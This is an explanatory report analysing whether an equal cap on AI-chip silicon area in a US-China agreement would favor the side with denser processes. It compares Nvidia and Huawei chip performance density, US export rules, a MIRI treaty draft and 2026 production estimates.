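# Whether equal caps on silicon area favor the state with denser chip-making processes

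## What would a cap on silicon area limit, and what do current rules count instead?

A silicon-area cap would limit the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies in a state's AI chips. A logic die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's calculations. The United States and China could adopt such a cap in an agreement to limit AI, as earlier treaties limited warships or missiles, though neither government has done so. Area is an appealing measure because it is physical and roughly follows how much each side manufactures. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading American chips, gets more arithmetic out of each square millimetre than SMIC, its Chinese counterpart. Two states with equal silicon areas would therefore hold unequal amounts of computing power, or compute.

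### Wafers, dies and process nodes

Chips begin as wafers, thin discs of silicon that are usually 300 millimetres across. A factory builds transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the arithmetic, on the wafer by projecting patterns of light onto it, layer after layer. It then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use for comparison, has a logic die of 814 mm². A wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², but rectangles do not fill a circle, so only roughly sixty H100 dies fit on one. Some of those will have defects, and the share that work is called the yield.

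In a finished AI chip, the logic die sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data the die is working on. Both usually sit on an interposer, a slab that carries the wiring between them.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N3P or SMIC's N+3. According to Intel's *Redefining Compute Through Process and Packaging*, node names matched the length of certain transistor features for decades. They are now closer to brand names, so "3-nanometre" is a poor guide to what a factory can do. Transistor density is a better guide. WikiChip's *Transistor Density* defines it as the number of transistors per unit of area, and engineers quote it in millions per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Newer nodes are usually denser. WikiChip warns against using density to compare different families of product, because designers leave different amounts of room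 for wiring and trade density against speed. Compute per square millimetre therefore depends on the design as well as the factory, and a cap on area would allow both to improve.

On the American side, Nvidia, Google and Amazon design chips and TSMC makes most of them. On the Chinese side, Huawei is the main designer and SMIC the main manufacturer. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the tools that print the finest patterns, so it prints some layers in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up 67 percent of the world's AI compute, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Huawei's share was small but growing. These shares are by designer rather than by owner, and some of Nvidia's chips are in China, so the shares overstate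 the gap between what the two countries can use.

### Why limit hardware at all

AI progress comes from better algorithms as well as more chips, but the usual reason for focusing a treaty on chips is that inspectors can find them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. They point out that AI chips are expensive and specialized, that frontier developers need thousands of them, and that the supply chain is concentrated enough for a coalition of states to track new chips from the factory onward. Research is much harder to monitor. Their draft agreement restricts it too, but relies on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers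 to check compliance.

That argument supports limits on chips in general, but it does not settle which unit a treaty should count. A treaty could count chips, compute, wafers, electricity or area, and each choice would reward a different kind of cheating and favor a different kind of state.

### What the cap would count

A cap could apply to the chips a state holds or to the chips it makes in a year. Either kind needs a rule for which silicon counts. The area counted here is that of the logic dies in finished AI chips, including on-die cache memory but excluding high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and interposers. Neither HBM nor interposers do the chip's main arithmetic, and an interposer can be larger than the logic die it carries, so including it could more than double the measured area.

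Dies that fail testing never reach a finished chip, so the convention does not count them, although they took the factory as much work to make as the good ones. A cap on wafers would include them.

Under a cap of one billion square millimetres, or a thousand square metres (about the area of four tennis courts), a state could have 1.23 million H100s if it used the whole allowance on them. Making them would take a little under 20,000 wafers if every die worked, and more in practice.

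### From area to compute

The standard American measure of a chip's speed is total processing performance, or TPP. The Commerce Department's export-control agency set out the current formula in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and including it puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800.

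The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Performance density is TPP divided by die area:

15,824 ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 19.4 per mm²

An H100-equivalent is 15,824 TPP, whatever hardware supplies it. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 is about 0.3 of an H100.

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance. The bureau calculates it from the highest rate that the manufacturer advertises, and the formula leaves out how fast the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, which often determines how much of the peak a user gets. Measured by TPP, a state's compute is its total silicon area multiplied by the average performance density of its chips. An area cap limits the area but not the performance density.

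### Area as a divisor in the 2023 export rule

American law already uses chip area but doesn't limit it. The October 2023 rule governs which AI chips need a license for export to China and certain other countries. For data center chips, the strictest tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second tier, which at first let exporters ship after notifying the government, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

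The bureau's stated reason for widening the controls was that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". An account by CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, helps explain why the bureau chose density. The 2022 rule had combined a limit on processing performance with a limit on how fast chips exchange data, and Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed under the second limit. CSET's analysts infer that officials also worried about Chinese firms buying many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones. Lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have dealt with that, but it would also have caught old data-center chips and gaming cards that officials did not want to control, whereas a density limit separates small modern chips from large old ones.

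The thresholds fit this explanation. A chip with a density of exactly 5.92 reaches 4,800 TPP at an area of 811 mm², almost the size of an H100 die. Splitting it into three equal chips would give each one 1,600 TPP at the same density, so all three would still be controlled.

The bureau divides by "applicable die area", which includes all logic dies made on a process node that uses non-planar transistors (transistors that stand up from the surface instead of lying flat). CSET notes that in practice this means nodes of about 16 nanometres and below. A Commerce official clarified in November 2023 that cache counts and separate memory stacks do not. The convention above therefore follows American practice closely, except that it has no exemption for older nodes.

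A treaty could borrow this definition, but the incentives would reverse. Under the export rule, a larger die lowers a chip's density and may take it out of the controls, so a designer who wants to sell to China gains from having more area. Under a cap, the same designer would want less area to be counted. For example, moving supporting circuits onto a separate die made on an old planar node would free up allowance under the American definition. Exporters have had little reason to look for the loopholes in "applicable die area" that matter for a treaty.

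Another detail of the 2023 rule supports using physical counts. According to CSET, foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, cannot easily work out TPP or density from the design files and mostly rely on what the customer tells them. So the bureau gave them a cruder test, under which a foundry must ask further questions if a design will have more than 50 billion transistors and use HBM. Die area is at least as easy to observe as either feature, because a foundry must know a die's size to print it.

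### Limits on quantity since 2025

The 2023 rule governs whether a given chip may go to a given buyer, but it doesn't cap totals. Later American rules cap total compute or the number of chips.

The first was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It set national limits, measured in TPP, on many countries' imports of advanced compute. It also limited where companies could put their own chips. One type of approved company could install no more than 25 percent of its aggregate TPP outside a specified group of countries, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the rule, the bureau declined to name TPP allocations for future years, saying that security needs and the AI industry were still changing. Any compute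 limit that is generous one year may be tight two years later.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule that did so also requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

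The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) came between those two and took effect in January. It allows case-by-case licenses to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50 percent of shipments of that product to customers in the United States. Because this limit compares shipments of the same product, it doesn't require a way to convert between better and worse silicon. A treaty between two states that make different chips in different factories could not use this method.

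Another of its conditions is closer to the idea behind an area cap. The exporter must certify that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced node for American users. The bureau is treating factory output as scarce, regardless of the chips' performance. But the condition protects American supply and sets no numerical limit.

### Proposals in Congress

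In April 2026 Representative Moolenaar introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, which would tie American chip exports to China's own production. One of its two limits, on individual chips, would be at most 110 percent of the performance of the best chip that China and the other "countries of concern" make for themselves. That benchmark chip would have to be in sustained production at a volume that meets at least a quarter of those countries' yearly demand for AI hardware, so making a few advanced chips would not raise the limit. If no chip qualified, the Commerce Department would refuse every export application.

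The limit on totals is a ratio. The department would presume against any license that would push the adversaries' combined AI hardware, including hardware they rent remotely, above 5 percent of the amount in the United States. The bill leaves the exact metrics to the department and the Director of National Intelligence, but they must include processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. They need not include area. The bill also makes it American policy to keep any adversary from approaching parity, so it does not aim for equal caps in any unit.

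Other chip bills are closer to becoming law than the SCALE Act. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of them for the annual defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists three. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, which bears on the node gap because SMIC's progress depends partly on such equipment. None of the three would cap China's total silicon.

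### A treaty draft, and the missing area cap

The MIRI draft of November 2025 is the most developed proposal for an agreement led by Washington and Beijing, and its limits are also set in compute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about two years of continuous use at their 16-bit peak to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the chip limit is reasonably consistent with the training ban. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction.

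None of these rules, bills and drafts caps silicon area or wafers, and no known published treaty draft does either. Arguments about such a cap therefore concern a design that nobody has negotiated, and there are two competing interpretations of it.

On one reading, an equal-area cap favors the leader, the side with the denser process nodes. If both sides fill the same area, the ratio of their compute equals the ratio of their performance densities, whatever the size of the cap. If the leader's chips hypothetically had three times the performance density of the laggard's, the leader would have three times the compute under a cap of either one million or one billion square millimetres. It could keep widening that lead through better nodes and designs without breaking the agreement. Anyone who thinks the danger or advantage lies in compute would therefore consider the treaty unequal.

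The other reading is that the cap treats both sides' effort alike. Each state may turn the same amount of silicon into AI chips, and if one gets more compute from it, that is due to its engineering, not the treaty. On this reading, an equal cap on compute would look lopsided because, with the same threefold gap, the laggard would have to make three times as much silicon as the leader to reach its allowance.

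So the same ratio measures the leader's extra compute under one kind of cap and the laggard's extra manufacturing under the other. Reading it as manufacturing effort assumes that a square millimetre takes both sides about the same effort to make. That assumption is weak because SMIC needs additional printing passes and may have to discard more dies, which a cap on finished chips would not count. The claim that the cap favors the leader also doesn't specify what the cap is being compared with. The United States has far more chips than China today, so it might give up more under an equal-area cap than with no agreement.

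## How much more compute does TSMC silicon give per square millimetre, and how much of that is the node?

Huawei's Ascend 950, released in 2026, has about 800 mm² of logic, and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 814 mm². On 8-bit numbers, the H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second and the fastest version of the 950 does 1,034 trillion. The older chip therefore does 1.9 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre, and Nvidia's later chips do a good deal more.

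The gap between the 950 and the H100 comes partly from the factories, since SMIC makes the 950 and TSMC makes the H100, and partly from the different circuits Huawei and Nvidia design. The two causes would matter differently under a cap because Huawei could improve its designs within any treaty, but it cannot get a node as dense as TSMC's without lithography machines that export controls keep out of China.

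### Performance density of five chips

Most of the figures come from a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chip makers state speed in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). Multiplying teraflops by the bit length gives TPP.

The top version of Huawei's Ascend 950 does 547 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, according to Huawei's white paper as summarized in Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. Epoch AI lists the chip as two dies of about 400 mm² each. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, does about 800 teraflops at 16 bits, according to TrendForce (2025). It joins two dies of the older 910B, each measuring 666 mm² in die photographs from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

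Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 teraflops on 4-bit numbers. Its predecessor, the B200, has the same Blackwell layout of two dies, and *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) lists the B200's total die area as 1,600 mm². Epoch AI estimates that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is about 17.5 times as fast as the 950 at 4 bits, or 35,000 teraflops. A Rubin package holds two compute dies, and no lithography machine in use can print a die much larger than 850 mm², so their combined area is at most about 1,700 mm².

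| Chip | Process | Logic area (mm²) | TPP (format) | TPP per mm² | Speed and area from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | TSMC, 7 nm class | 1,331 | 12,800 (16-bit) | 9.6 | TrendForce; Tom's Hardware |
| Ascend 950, top version | SMIC N+3 | about 800 | 8,752 (16-bit) | 10.9 | Lockwood; Epoch AI |
| H100 | TSMC, 5 nm class | 814 | 15,824 (16-bit) | 19.4 | Epoch AI; Nvidia |
| B300 | TSMC, 5 nm class | about 1,600 | 54,000 (4-bit) | 33.8 | Epoch AI; Scheffler and colleagues |
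| Rubin | TSMC N3P | at most 1,700 | 140,000 (4-bit) | at least 82 | Epoch AI |

The formats differ because the American rule uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. On that basis, the B300 has 3.1 times the 950's performance density, and Rubin has at least 7.5 times. All five chips are well above the 5.92 TPP per mm² at which the strictest American export tier begins.

The Huawei figures depend on which version of the 950 is counted. Huawei sells the chip with 36, 32 or 28 of its main computing cores switched on, and an area cap would count the whole die in each case. The systems Huawei advertises use the slower versions. *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists 31.1 petaflops (thousands of teraflops) at 16 bits for 64 chips, or 486 teraflops each, which matches the 32-core version. The eight chips in Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* match the 28-core version.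 Performance density falls to 9.7 for the 32-core version and 8.5 for the 28-core version. Nvidia also switches off cores. The H100's die has room for 18,432 of Nvidia's general-purpose cores, and the fastest version on sale uses 16,896.

The 950 has its input and output circuitry on two small separate dies, and Rubin also moves it off the compute dies, while Blackwell keeps it on them. The areas above cover only compute dies. If a treaty also counted the separate dies, the densities of the 950 and Rubin would fall, but the B300's would not.

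### The number format changes the ratio

AI developers use short numbers where they can, because these need less circuitry and memory. A chip's speed usually doubles each time the number length halves, so its TPP stays the same. The B300 is an exception, because its speed roughly triples between 8 bits and 4. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,500 teraflops at 8 bits and about 14,000 at 4 bits, rounded up from the 13,500 used here. It doesn't list a 16-bit speed, but the usual halving gives 2,250.

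| Format | Ascend 950 | H100 | B300 | B300 relative to 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10.9 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 2.1 |
| 8-bit | 10.3 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 2.2 |
| 4-bit | 10.0 | not supported | 33.8 | 3.4 |

Nvidia's advantage per square millimetre is therefore a little over twofold at the longer formats and more than threefold at 4 bits. The relevant figure depends on the work. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, which is often enough for running a finished model, but training mostly needs more precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to trends that mix formats, since bit lengths cannot keep shrinking, and the same objection applies to TPP. Under a treaty that measured compute by TPP, the B300's lead would be one and a half times its lead at 8 bits.

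The 910C is hard to compare because it supports 8-bit integers but neither 8-bit nor 4-bit floating-point numbers, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The 950 added both floating-point formats, which makes it much more useful per square millimetre for current models than the small rise from 9.6 to 10.9 suggests.

### Equal bandwidth per square millimetre

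TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model generates text because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory. The 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, reads 4 terabytes per second and has 800 mm² of logic. The B300 reads 8 terabytes per second and has 1,600 mm². Both chips therefore read 5 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of logic.

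For work limited by memory bandwidth, an equal-area cap would treat the 950DT and the B300 about equally. But the 950PR, which has the same compute dies as the 950DT with cheaper memory, gets only 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the 910C gets 2.4. Epoch AI expects the PR to make up most of Huawei's 950 output in 2026 because high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second, or about 13 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is 2.6 times the 950DT's figure.

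Die size also helps explain the parity. Data enters a die through connections along its edges, so a chip's bandwidth depends on its perimeter, while its arithmetic depends on its area. A square die of 400 mm² has 0.20 mm of edge per square millimetre, and one of 800 mm² has 0.14. Huawei probably chose small dies because fewer of them have defects, but they also give it 40 percent more edge per square millimetre. The logic node has little to do with any of this, since the bandwidth comes from memory makers rather than SMIC.

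### How dense is SMIC's best process?

Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P process at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice the 113 million it gives for SMIC's N+3. The SMIC figure agrees with a physical examination of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut through the processor and measured its cross-section under an electron microscope (Ahmad and Wagner 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). For comparison, it did the same with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an older 7-nanometre-class process.

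Chips repeat small standard blocks called cells. How densely these pack depends largely on cell height and on the spacing between transistor gates, called the gate pitch. SemiAnalysis measured a cell height of 228 nanometres on N+3 and 240 on N6, and a gate pitch of 57 nanometres on both.

Turning those lengths into a density takes a convention, because real chips mix many kinds of cell. The usual one, which Mark Bohr of Intel promoted, gives 60 percent weight to a simple logic gate and 40 percent to a larger storage cell. Angstronomics, a semiconductor analysis site, spells out the sizes. The gate packs 4 transistors into a width of 3 gate pitches, and the storage cell packs 32 into 19. For N+3 the calculation runs:

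- logic gate: 4 ÷ (3 × 57 × 228 nm²) = 102.6 million per mm²
- storage cell: 32 ÷ (19 × 57 × 228 nm²) = 129.6 million per mm²
- weighted average: 0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4 million per mm²

This matches the published figure exactly. The same steps give 107.7 for N6, also as published, so SMIC's best process is slightly denser than a TSMC process that uses extreme-ultraviolet machines. Angstronomics gets 90.6 for TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, N7, and 137.6 for its 5-nanometre process, N5, which it measured on an Apple phone chip. Based on TSMC's statements, the industry had credited N5 with over 170.

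SMIC reached this density by using only two fins (the upright ridges that carry current) for each transistor, placing contacts directly over the gates and printing the tightest wiring layer in four patterning steps, where N6 appears to need only two. This approach also affects speed. TSMC offers a second set of cells with three fins, which are larger and drive more current, while SemiAnalysis found only the two-fin set in the Kirin chip. Angstronomics calculates 92.3 million transistors per square millimetre for the three-fin cells on N5, and notes that the H100's average density is about the same. The H100 thus delivers more compute per square millimetre than the 950, even though its transistors are packed less tightly than N+3 allows.

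The teardown is less certain evidence about AI chips. SemiAnalysis took its measurements from a handful of cuts in a 140 mm² phone processor. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* separately identified the process as N+3 and described it as clearly less advanced than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 would not be viable for large AI dies because too few would work, whereas Epoch AI places the 950 on N+3. The 950 was in commercial use by September, so SMIC can make it on some process. If that process were N+2, the previous one, the density would be lower, at roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre, based on cells 252 nanometres high and a gate pitch of about 63 nanometres.

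### What goes into performance density

A chip's TPP per square millimetre is the product of a few quantities:

TPP per mm² = 2 × bit length × clock speed × multipliers per mm²

multipliers per mm² = transistor density × share of transistors in multipliers ÷ transistors per multiplier

Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, is a good example because its layout is public. TechInsights reports 32 cores running at 1 gigahertz, each with 4,096 units that do one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle. That is 131,072 units on a 456 mm² die, or 287 per square millimetre. With clock speed in trillions of cycles per second, the performance density is 2 × 16 × 0.001 × 287, or 9.2.

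Transistor density is the factor most clearly due to the node. It gives Rubin a twofold advantage, but the H100 and B300, which come from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, an advantage of only about 1.2 times (137.6 against 113.4). These ratios may overstate the node's contribution because they apply to logic. The on-chip memory that makes up much of a processor has barely shrunk in TSMC's recent generations, and the circuits that connect a chip to the outside hardly shrink at all. As a rough guide to its 3-nanometre process, TSMC assumed a chip that was half logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits. If only the logic became twice as dense, that chip would shrink by a factor of 1.3.

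The designer mostly decides the **share of transistors that multiply**. The rest go to caches, control circuits, general-purpose processing and links to other chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei used part of the 950's area to support a programming model like Nvidia's, which makes the chip easier to use but doesn't raise its peak speed. Assuming each of the 950's cores has as many multipliers as a core of the 2019 chip, the 950 has about 184 multipliers per square millimetre, compared with 287 on the 2019 chip.

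On the same assumption, the 950's published speeds imply a clock of about 1.65 gigahertz, after subtracting the contribution of its auxiliary vector units. Clock speed is tied to power, because a chip that runs faster produces more heat, which has to be removed. A 950PR card draws just under 600 watts, or about 0.75 watts per square millimetre of logic. The B300 is rated at 1,100 watts, or about 0.69 per square millimetre. Both power figures include memory. Since the two draw nearly the same power per square millimetre, the chip that uses less energy per operation can do more operations in the same area, and at 8 bits the B300 does about three times as many per watt.

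Some of that efficiency comes from the node. TSMC's newer transistors run at lower voltage for the same speed, and Ahmad and Wagner stress that N+3's density does not bring comparable performance or efficiency. Their processor tests allow a crude estimate. Apple's M1 core from 2020, built on N5, is 57 percent faster than the Kirin's main core at about the same power. It does 35 percent more work per clock cycle, largely because of its design, and the rest of its lead comes from a 16 percent higher clock speed. That 16 percent is only a rough indication of the node's contribution, because a phone or laptop core does not represent an AI chip well and a wider core is easier to build when transistors are plentiful.

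**Number format** affects TPP because the circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers. Short formats can therefore give more TPP from the same transistors if the designer builds for them, which accounts for the extra factor of 1.5 that the B300 gains at 4 bits. Huawei could use the same approach on any node.

### Huawei's chips before and after the move to SMIC

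Huawei's 910C and 950 can be used to compare its chips made by TSMC with those made by SMIC. Some accounts, including Lockwood's, say SMIC made the 910C's dies. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that every 910B and 910C that the American government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies, which Huawei got by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company. The dispute matters little here, since SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N7 have nearly the same transistor density.

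From N7 to N+3, transistor density rises by 25 percent, but performance density at 16 bits rises by only 14 percent in the top version of the 950 and hardly at all in the 32-core version. Huawei lost no compute per square millimetre by moving from Taiwan to a Chinese factory, but it did not get the full benefit of the denser process either. Its performance density has risen from about 9 in the original 910 of 2019 to about 11 seven years later.

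A chip's cores can be larger because of its design as well as its manufacturing process. The 910B's die is 46 percent larger than the 910's but has 25 cores instead of 32, so each core takes up nearly twice the area. When the die photographs appeared, Tom's Hardware thought the likely reason was a much less dense SMIC process, and called a costly redesign of the cores unlikely. If the 910B's dies came from TSMC, most of the difference must lie in the design. CSET compared the two generations and found a gain of 80 teraflops, attributing half to a faster clock, a quarter to additional vector units, and a quarter to a change in how Huawei counts peak speed. *StrataCL* (2026), a study of communication software for Huawei's large systems, describes 24 working cores on each die of the 910C, one fewer than the photographs show.

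### Nvidia's generations on old and new nodes

Nvidia's record shows how much a designer can do while the node stands still. The H100, B200 and B300 all come from TSMC's 5-nanometre family. At its best format each reaches:

- H100 (2022): 19.4 per mm²
- B200 (2024): 25.0 per mm²
- B300 (2025): 33.8 per mm²

That is a gain of 1.7 times, with at most a slight improvement in the process. The B200 and B300 are especially easy to compare because they have the same area. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 has far fewer units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need and AI developers mostly do not, and Nvidia used the room for its AI-oriented tensor cores. At 8 bits, the B300 provides only 1.2 times as much compute per square millimetre as the H100, so most of the gain since 2022 has come from using shorter numbers.

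Where the node changed, performance density rose by more than transistor density did. Nvidia's 2020 A100, made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, has a TPP of 4,992 on an 826 mm² die, or 6.0 per mm², according to Nvidia's specifications. From the A100 to the H100, performance density rose by a factor of 3.2 and logic density by a factor of 1.5. From the B300 to Rubin, performance density rose by a factor of at least 2.4 and logic density by a factor of about 1.6.

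Huawei's Ascend 910 came out in 2019, a year before the A100, and had about 50% more performance density on the same class of TSMC silicon. This is evidence against the idea that Huawei's designers are simply worse. Nvidia has since improved much faster, with better nodes and the money and customers to redesign every year or two.

The H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market to meet the export rules, uses the same die design as the H200. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, but an inspector measuring the silicon would find the two chips identical.

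### Ogopogo, and why it proves less than it seems to

A design study by Scheffler and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna appears to test this directly. They estimated the performance of Ogopogo, an open-source processor with four dies of 112 mm² each on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. They put its peak at 41.1 billion operations per second per square millimetre, compared with 54.2 billion for Nvidia's B200. Ogopogo was therefore within 24 percent of the B200 despite using a node one generation older, and it was 19 percent ahead after adjusting for the node.

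The comparison is for 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia has been cutting back on, so it may not hold for AI work. If it did, it would be strong evidence that a lagging state could close most of the gap through chip design. The comparison also counts only the part of each die devoted to computing, which the researchers estimated for the B200 from a published picture as 737 of its 1,600 mm². Over whole dies, which a cap would count, Ogopogo is only 8 percent behind.

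The result reverses at the number formats AI uses, where Nvidia's B200 has about 17 times Ogopogo's performance density. Ogopogo's 64-bit arithmetic units can each split into eight 8-bit lanes, so its peak at 8 bits should be at most about 82 teraflops. That is a TPP of about 660, or 1.5 per mm², compared with 25 for the B200. The B200 is denser because it has large blocks of hardware that only multiply short numbers. Ogopogo is also a concept whose speed and area come from software layouts, and nobody has manufactured it. It does show that a team of academics can come close to Nvidia per square millimetre at a task Nvidia neglects, so a designer's priorities can make up for most of a generation of process technology. It can't be used to estimate what SMIC's customers could achieve on AI chips.

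### How much to credit to the node

Dividing each performance gap by the ratio of transistor densities leaves a remainder for everything else:

| Comparison | Gap in TPP per mm² | Logic density | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 over 910C, 16-bit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| H100 over 950, 8-bit | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| B300 over 950, 8-bit | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| B300 over 950, 4-bit | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
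| Rubin over 950, 4-bit | at least 8.2 | 2.0 | at least 4.2 |

Part of the remainder also comes from the node, because TSMC's transistors are faster and more efficient. Adding the 16 percent from the Apple comparison would raise the node's contribution to the B300's lead from a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. If SMIC made the 950 on N+2 after all, the node would contribute a factor of about 1.7, which is most of the 2.2-fold gap at 8 bits. If SMIC used N+3, which is likelier, the node and the design contribute about equally at 8 bits, and design contributes clearly more at 4 bits.

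Rubin is different because its node is twice as dense. The node accounts for a factor of around two in Rubin's lead, perhaps somewhat more once efficiency is included and somewhat less if much of the die is memory. That leaves a factor of about four that the node doesn't explain. If Huawei could move the 950's design to N3P and double its density, the chip would reach about 20 per mm² at 4 bits, a quarter of Rubin's figure. If Nvidia had to make the B300 on N+3, the chip would probably lose between a sixth and a third of its performance density and still have more than twice the 950's.

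Under an equal-area cap, the leader's advantage would come from more than denser process nodes. For chips on sale in 2026, the larger part of the advantage at 4 bits comes from Nvidia's engineering, which Huawei could in principle copy, starting with more 4-bit multipliers. It might not want to. The 950DT does about 500 operations at 4 bits for each byte it can read from memory, and the B300 does about 1,700. Adding arithmetic to the 950 without faster memory would raise its TPP but do little for work already limited by memory speed. Some of Huawei's low performance density is therefore a sensible response to its shortage of good memory, and would probably change if the shortage eased.

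## Compared with what does an equal-area cap favor the leader?

An equal-area cap favors the leader compared with an equal cap on compute. Compared with today's output, it disadvantages the leader, because Nvidia produces several times as much AI silicon as Huawei. A cap set near Huawei's output would eliminate most US production and, at first, reduce China's very little.

### What Huawei and Nvidia make in a year

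Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. It builds the Huawei figure from the memory that Huawei can get for each model. Multiplying the number of each model by its logic area gives Huawei's total silicon:

| Chip | Units | Logic area per chip (mm²) | Total area (billion mm²) | Compute (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
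| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 800 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 1,331 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| All | 1,500,000 | | 1.43 | 0.89 |

The last column compares each chip's speed with the H100's at 8 bits, or at 16 bits for the 910C. Epoch AI's own total is 0.88 million.

Nvidia's 2026 chips are mostly B300s, with about 1,600 mm² of logic, and Rubins, for which HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives about the same area. That makes 5.9 million × 1,600 mm², or 9.4 billion mm². Epoch AI puts the compute of these chips at 23 million H100-equivalents. The gaps are therefore:

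- compute: 23 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 26
- area: 9.4 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 6.6
- compute per unit of area: 26 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 4

The fourfold figure is larger than the B300's 2.2-fold advantage over the 950 at 8 bits because Nvidia's output includes Rubin. If Rubin does half as many operations at 8 bits as at 4, about a quarter of Nvidia's chips must be Rubins for the total to reach 23 million.

All of these counts are uncertain. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5 times either way from the central estimate. At the extremes most favorable to Huawei, its 2026 compute reaches 6 percent of Nvidia's, still a 17-fold gap. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, assumed one million Huawei chips in a middle case and two million in an aggressive one, against 6.75 million from Nvidia. Huawei's share was under 3 percent in the first case and about 5 percent in the second.

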